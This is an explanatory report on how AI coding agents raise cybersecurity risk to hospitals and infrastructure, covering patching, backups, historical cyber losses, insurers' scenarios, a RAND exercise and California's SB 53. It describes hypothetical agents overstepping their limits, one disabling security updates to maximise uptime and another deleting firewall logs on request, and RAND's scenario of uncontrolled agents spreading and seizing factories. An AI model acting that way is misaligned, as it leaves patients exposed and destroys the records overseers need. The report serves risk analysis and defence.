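Coding agents weaken review mainly by producing more code to read. If a programmer has two hours a day for reviews and the number of proposed changes rises from 8 to 16, the time for each falls from 15 minutes to 7.5. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output doubled.

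One response is to save people's attention for the changes that matter most. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. These actions can be hard to identify. The scheduling supplier's agent was fixing a display fault, so a rule based on its task would have let the date change through. The supplier would need a rule based on what the agent had altered, such as requiring approval for any change to stored bookings.

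### Patching

A patch removes a flaw before a worm can use it, as Microsoft's fix did on the computers that had it when WannaCry arrived. There is now very little time to install one. In the third quarter of 2026, attacks began an average of three days after a flaw's disclosure, and 71% of exploitation started within a week, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

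Most organisations take far longer than a week to install patches. The median time to finish rose from 32 days to 43, according to the telecommunications company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as summarised in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Poireault cites a median of 87 days from Moody's for flaws that attackers are known to use.

AI may be shortening the time further. Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The number of flaws exploited before a fix existed rose only from 8 a month to 11, so the number exploited after they were public rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, which can reveal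 how to exploit a flaw on machines that still lack the fix.

Patching also does not change default passwords or correct badly configured servers, the weaknesses that the NCSC says the new hacking frameworks mostly use. It may not remove an attacker who got in earlier, as Charles Carmakal of Mandiant warned in September about flaws in widely used network equipment.

A coding agent can install patches faster than people can, but it can also skip them. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent told to maximize uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Such an agent could leave a hospital exposed without anyone attacking the agent itself.

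### Waiting before installing new versions

A hospital that waits a few days before installing an update gives other customers time to find the update's faults. This works well against poisoned packages, because people usually discover them within a day.

But waiting works only if somebody else goes first. If all 200 hospitals wait three days, they will all see a blank list on the third day. Waiting also fails against faults that take longer to appear, such as the one behind Microsoft's outage in November.

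During the wait, a coding agent at one of the hospitals could install each new version on a spare server, load a copy of the hospital's real bookings and compare the theatre lists from the old and new versions. That test would have exposed the date change within minutes, because it uses old bookings, and the supplier's own tests did not. The agent would need access to patients' bookings but not to the live system.

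### Manual working and backups

Paper records and manual controls are useful whatever caused the failure, as Ireland's hospitals and Ukraine's power companies found. Working manually is slower, so it limits harm better over hours or days than over weeks. It also depends on people who remember how to do it, and there may be fewer of them once agents have done the routine work for several years.

Backups determine how long an organisation has to work manually. They need to be recent and beyond the reach of whatever damaged the original. Maersk's backups of its login records were all within reach of the damage, except for one copy that a power cut had disconnected.

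Coding agents make that separation more important, because an agent with full control of a cloud account can usually delete the backups stored in it, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. The scheduling supplier should keep at least one copy that neither the agent nor the programmer running it can delete.

A recent backup may also contain the problem. The attackers in Ireland were inside the health service's network for eight weeks before they encrypted anything. If they had altered the service's software on the first day, engineers might have needed a backup more than eight weeks old to be sure of a clean copy, and staff would have had to re-enter every appointment and test result recorded since. A faulty update causes less of this trouble if someone notices it within hours, as the hospitals did with their theatre lists.

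### Where the limits conflict

The available figures do not show whether it is safer to install fixes quickly or to wait. Google's numbers imply that attackers will use about two in every 1,000 newly disclosed flaws, and Rapid7's suggest that most of those attacks begin within a week. If one fix in 1,000 stops an important system, as in the invented example of hurried patching, a hospital that waits a week before installing 1,000 fixes leaves about two exploited flaws open and may avoid one outage. The two flaws are a danger only if somebody attacks that hospital, but an attack could do much more harm than a bad fix.

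A mixed policy is better than applying either rule to everything. Within hours, hospitals can repair internet-facing systems and any flaw that attackers are already using, and they can wait a few days to install other updates. Suppliers would have to release security fixes separately from new features. If the scheduling supplier puts an urgent fix and the change to the theatre calendar in the same update, a hospital cannot install one without the other.

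Automating patching creates a different conflict, because an agent that patches every machine needs power over all of them. In another of the Five Eyes agencies' invented cases, an organisation gives an agent wide access so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which investigators would need after an attack.

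Uniform systems are easier to defend as well as easier to infect. A hospital group with one scheduling product can train one team and install a repair everywhere in an evening. With four products, it needs people who understand all four, and each supplier has less income to spend on security. Suppose 200 hospitals switch from one product to four, and this doubles each product's chance of failure from 5% to 10% a year. The average number of hospitals stopped each year doubles from 10 to 20, but the chance that all 200 stop in the same year falls from one in 20 to one in 10,000 if the products fail independently. For essential services, that is probably worth accepting, because neighbouring hospitals can absorb a small failure but not a national one.

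Responding to an attack can also do harm. Disconnecting a hospital stops a worm from spreading beyond it but cuts off the laboratories and ambulances that depend on its systems. With the Tensorlake worm, cancelling a stolen token can trigger more malicious code, so defenders need to isolate the infected machine first.

### What defenders gain from AI

AI lets defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do. The NCSC's Project DROMOS used leading models to search British government code and found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. The British government is also spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national automated defence system, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

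Finding a flaw helps only those who install the fix. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, which companies use for remote access, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement. Half of the flaws that Google credits AI with finding let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at the most sensitive software. That is a sensible choice for defenders, but attackers also learn where to look from each announcement.

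Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* says the NCSC expects well-funded organisations to benefit most from AI, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. Many hospitals are in this position, while many large banks are well funded.

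### What official advice asks for

The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also ask organisations to introduce agents gradually, strictly limit their permissions and monitor them continuously. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience and the ability to undo changes ahead of efficiency.

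On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Its officials wrote that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, and that none of the weaknesses were new. Its annual review of 337 serious incidents supports this, since no use of AI it had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. The advice that followed was mostly familiar: organisations should know which of their systems face the internet, close off those that don't need to, fix the rest, keep detailed logs and limit how many requests one account can make.

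The finding is good evidence that ordinary defences still work against criminals with AI tools. It is weaker evidence about coding agents inside a trusted supplier, because it is based on attacks from outside. Preventable attacks also happen when organisations do not follow good practice, as happened with WannaCry in the NHS.

A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh called for more urgency. He asked organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, keep tested backups, and make sure they could isolate damaged systems while critical services continued. He also advised taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them properly. For a hospital, that could mean giving up a working scanner that it cannot afford to replace.

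The advice on agents differs from common practice, because many people already use coding agents to deploy and configure software. Under the Five Eyes guidance, the scheduling supplier could let its agent write the fix for the theatre calendar, but a person would have to approve its release to 200 hospitals.

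## How large the damage could be

Even when these limits failed, past outbreaks cost less than a bad year of storms, floods and earthquakes. The losses in insurers' worst-case scenarios are far larger. In the scenario whose calculations are explained most clearly, the loss is large mainly because the power stays off for so long.

### Losses since 1998

Tom Johansmeyer, who tried to trace the $10 billion attributed to NotPetya, lists 24 "cyber catastrophes" from 1998 to 2024 in *Rewriting History* (2026). Each cost more than $800 million in 2025 prices and hit many victims at once, so the list leaves out large losses at a single company. Together, they cost about $356 billion.

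| Event | Year | Loss in 2025 prices | Published estimates, in the prices of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $73 billion | $30 billion to $37 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $73 billion | $4 billion to $38.5 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $40 billion | $9 billion to $20 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $32 billion | $8 billion to $15 billion |
| Yaha | 2003 | $22 billion | One estimate, $11 billion |
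| NotPetya | 2017 | $13 billion | $3 billion to $57 billion |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1 billion to $5.4 billion |

The five largest events on the list were all worms that spread mainly by email. About 82% of the losses date from before 2005, and no event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. Johansmeyer suggests that security has improved as the internet has matured.

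The early figures are poorly supported, however. Many come from popular articles that seem to be copied from one another, and the figures for eight events come entirely from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer describes the estimate for one 1998 virus as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". If the early estimates are too high, the later decline in losses is less steep than it looks.

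Some later figures are probably too low. The $1.6 billion figure is the attack's expected cost to Change Healthcare's parent company, so it excludes losses at hospitals and pharmacies that could not get paid. Microsoft's outage last month is too recent for the list, but if the early estimate of $7 billion is right, it was the costliest event since NotPetya.

Natural disasters cost far more than cyber catastrophes. Johansmeyer's paper gives $320 billion for natural disasters in 2024, nearly as much as all the cyber catastrophes in the 27-year record. Johansmeyer's January 2026 slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, put that year's cost at $635.8 billion. Between 1998 and 2021, natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion, nearly 14 times as much as cyber catastrophes, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

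Johansmeyer argues that cyber losses stay lower because people can reverse the damage. After a hurricane, crews may have to clear debris to reach tens of thousands of separate repair sites, while engineers can often restore software from a copy. This explains most of the events on the list well, but it would not apply to an attack that burned out generators or large transformers.

### Why a short record says little about the worst case

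Cyber losses appear to be heavy-tailed, meaning a few huge events account for much of the total. SoBig and MyDoom make up 41% of Johansmeyer's total, and the average loss is about three times the median. When losses are heavy-tailed, the next event can be several times larger than any on record.

A common way to describe such losses is a power law:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a

Here P is the share of events that cost more than x, m is the smallest loss that counts, and a determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With m at $0.8 billion, the value of a that best fits Johansmeyer's 24 losses is about 0.5. The share of events costing more than $1 trillion would then be the square root of 0.8/1,000, or about one in 35. At roughly one event a year, a loss that large would occur about every 40 years.

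A lognormal curve, which falls off faster for very large losses, also fits the 24 losses reasonably well. Under that curve, fewer than one in 5,000 losses would exceed $1 trillion. The data are therefore consistent with a disaster of that size happening within many people's lifetimes, or possibly never happening.

The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 76% chance (0.99^27) of not appearing in a 27-year record. Nearly all of that record predates AI agents that could break into a computer.

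### What the worst-case scenarios assume

Because the record is short, researchers have also built scenarios. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) describes one by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute in California. They imagined a hostile state spending months on a worm that attacked unknown flaws in Windows, destroyed data and left some computers unable to start. Assuming 50 million infected computers, they estimated $50 billion in damage, or $1,000 per computer. Slightly higher values for lost work, lost data and repairs raised the total above $100 billion for the same number of infections.

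Weaver and Paxson left out knock-on losses and any effect on critical infrastructure. Stuart Staniford, a third researcher, took his name off the paper because he thought the estimate was too low. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the damage from SoBig, a real worm that did not wipe computers but supposedly cost $37 billion the year before. Either the worst case was too mild or, more likely, the SoBig figure is too high.

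*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which attackers hide malware in the control rooms of American power stations and use it to wreck 50 generators. Fifteen states and Washington DC lose power, affecting 93 million people. Half the area has electricity again within three days, but some places wait weeks, partly because utilities will not reconnect undamaged generators until they know what went wrong.

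The study has three versions. The fourth column converts partial outages into the equivalent number of days with no power anywhere in the region.

| Time to restore 90% of supply | Generators damaged | Loss to the US economy over five years | Equivalent days without power | Loss per equivalent day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50 | $243 billion | 3.8 | $64 billion |
| 3 weeks | 50 | $544 billion | 8.1 | $67 billion |
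| 4 weeks | 100 | $1,024 billion | 13.8 | $74 billion |

Most of the difference between $243 billion and $1 trillion comes from the length of the outage, because the loss per day hardly changes. Losing the same 50 generators for one extra week more than doubles the cost.

The daily cost depends on the researchers' assumptions that exports from the affected area would stop completely and that consumption and workers' productivity would halve. Businesses' direct loss of sales is about a quarter of the total, and the rest comes from wider effects over five years. Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but technologically possible.

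The largest estimate is for an attack on a major financial payments system. Lloyd's (2023), again working with Cambridge, put the worldwide cost at $3.5 trillion over five years. That is about ten times Johansmeyer's total for all 24 past events, but less than 1% of world output over that period. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Lloyd's announcement omits how long payments stop in each version, so outsiders cannot check whether duration matters as much as it does in the blackout study.

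Lloyd's also gives conflicting probabilities for the mildest version. It puts the chance at 3.32% within five years, but calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance in that time. If 3.32% is the chance in a single year, Lloyd's expected loss of $140 billion is a yearly figure too. The British government has judged a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

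In a third Lloyd's scenario, made with the risk-modelling company Cyence, a major attack on cloud services would cost about $53 billion on average but could cost $121.4 billion, more than Hurricane Katrina (Fortune, 2017).

These totals are not directly comparable. Weaver and Paxson counted damaged computers and lost work, while Lloyd's counted lost output across whole economies for years afterwards. The American Academy of Actuaries has tried to make extreme scenarios comparable with a model that first estimates the damage to the sectors hit directly, then the effects on other sectors as the first ones recover. Johansmeyer doubts that such extreme predictions can be very credible with so little data behind them. That is a fair criticism of the probabilities, but the blackout study is still useful for showing how much an extra week would cost.

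### RAND's exercise with rogue agents

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour crisis exercise centred on AI agents, which RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

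At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

The exercise tested how officials might respond. Their choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if the agents were acting alone, they needed China's help to contain them. They also had no list of the systems that most needed to be disconnected and no good way to shut down only the dangerous ones. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

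That pessimism is not evidence about what agents can do, because Smith and colleagues wrote the deaths and the worldwide spread into the scenario and did not test whether real agents could cause either. The exercise also did not estimate the economic damage or compare how well different defences would work. Its most realistic element may be the delay in finding the culprit, which also happened after the break-in at Hugging Face.

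RAND has since helped run similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

### Whether agents remove the old limits

Past outbreaks stayed small partly because a national disaster happens only when several safeguards fail together. If there are five safeguards that fail independently, and each fails in one attack out of ten, all five fail in one attack out of 100,000. If AI agents raise each failure rate to one in three, all five fail in one attack out of 243, or about 400 times as often, even though each safeguard still works most of the time.

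The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who fear a much larger outbreak give little weight to the historical record. Agents seem to weaken several safeguards at once, because they can try another attack when a patch blocks the first, and the best models can cross strong network barriers.

Experience so far counts against this view. Ordinary defences could have prevented nearly all the AI-run attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency has seen, and this autumn's campaign against online shops does not appear to have spread from one victim to the next. If criminals run agents on this scale for another year or two and outbreaks still stop at the first organisation, self-sustaining spread will look much less likely. It would also look much less likely if a strong AI worm failed, in a test, to spread through a well-segmented network with an alert security team.

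Others put more weight on institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson also wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy.

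For cascading failures, this argument is strongest when it comes to recovery. The blackout study suggests that losses grow with the length of an outage, and offline backups or crews who can close breakers by hand shorten an outage regardless of the attacker's skill. Utilities have also been slow to connect AI to their control systems, which gives them time to prepare.

But slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves, as the long delays in installing patches and restoring Ireland's health service showed. Software suppliers are adopting coding agents quickly. The case for resilience would look much weaker if agents destroyed an organisation's backups, or kept breaking into its systems faster than engineers could rebuild them. It would also be weaker if large utilities gave agents control of live equipment within a year or two.

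The two views are partly compatible, because agents could make serious outages more common while good preparation kept each one short. They differ on whether an attacker could prevent recovery in many places at once, and no known incident involving AI agents has come close to testing that.

### What counts as catastrophic in law

California's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the losses in the insurers' scenarios. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that developers must disclose how they assess and reduce such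 risks.

The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law requires both the harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the deaths, damage and conduct together as if any one were enough.

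The table applies that test to several cases, supposing in the last two that AI agents carried out the attack on their own.

| Case | Enough harm? | Conduct the law covers? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty theatre calendar update at 200 hospitals | Probably not | No, because it was a mistake |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| Hijacked agent sends a destructive worm to 200 hospitals | Probably | Yes, if no person meaningfully oversees the attack |
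| RAND's attack, first day | Not from the 26 deaths alone | Yes |
| Lloyd's blackout | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Lloyd's attack on payments | Unclear | Yes |

The payments scenario is the most expensive, but it might not meet the property test. Most of the $3.5 trillion is lost output, and a court might not treat a sale that never happened as lost property. An attack that destroyed $1 billion of equipment would meet the test more easily, even though it would cost far less in total.

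Hospital deaths could reach the threshold. Suppose a destructive worm hits the 200 hospitals when each has 50 Medicare patients. If the patients' death rate rises by 1.27 percentage points, as Neprash and colleagues estimated for ransomware attacks, about 127 more of the 10,000 patients would die in hospital. The margin of error runs from about 40 to 230 deaths, and some of those patients might have died within weeks anyway.

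If the scheduling supplier's agent wiped the same hospitals' records by mistake, just as many patients might die. The law's definition would probably not cover those deaths, because the agent would not have attacked anyone, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control.
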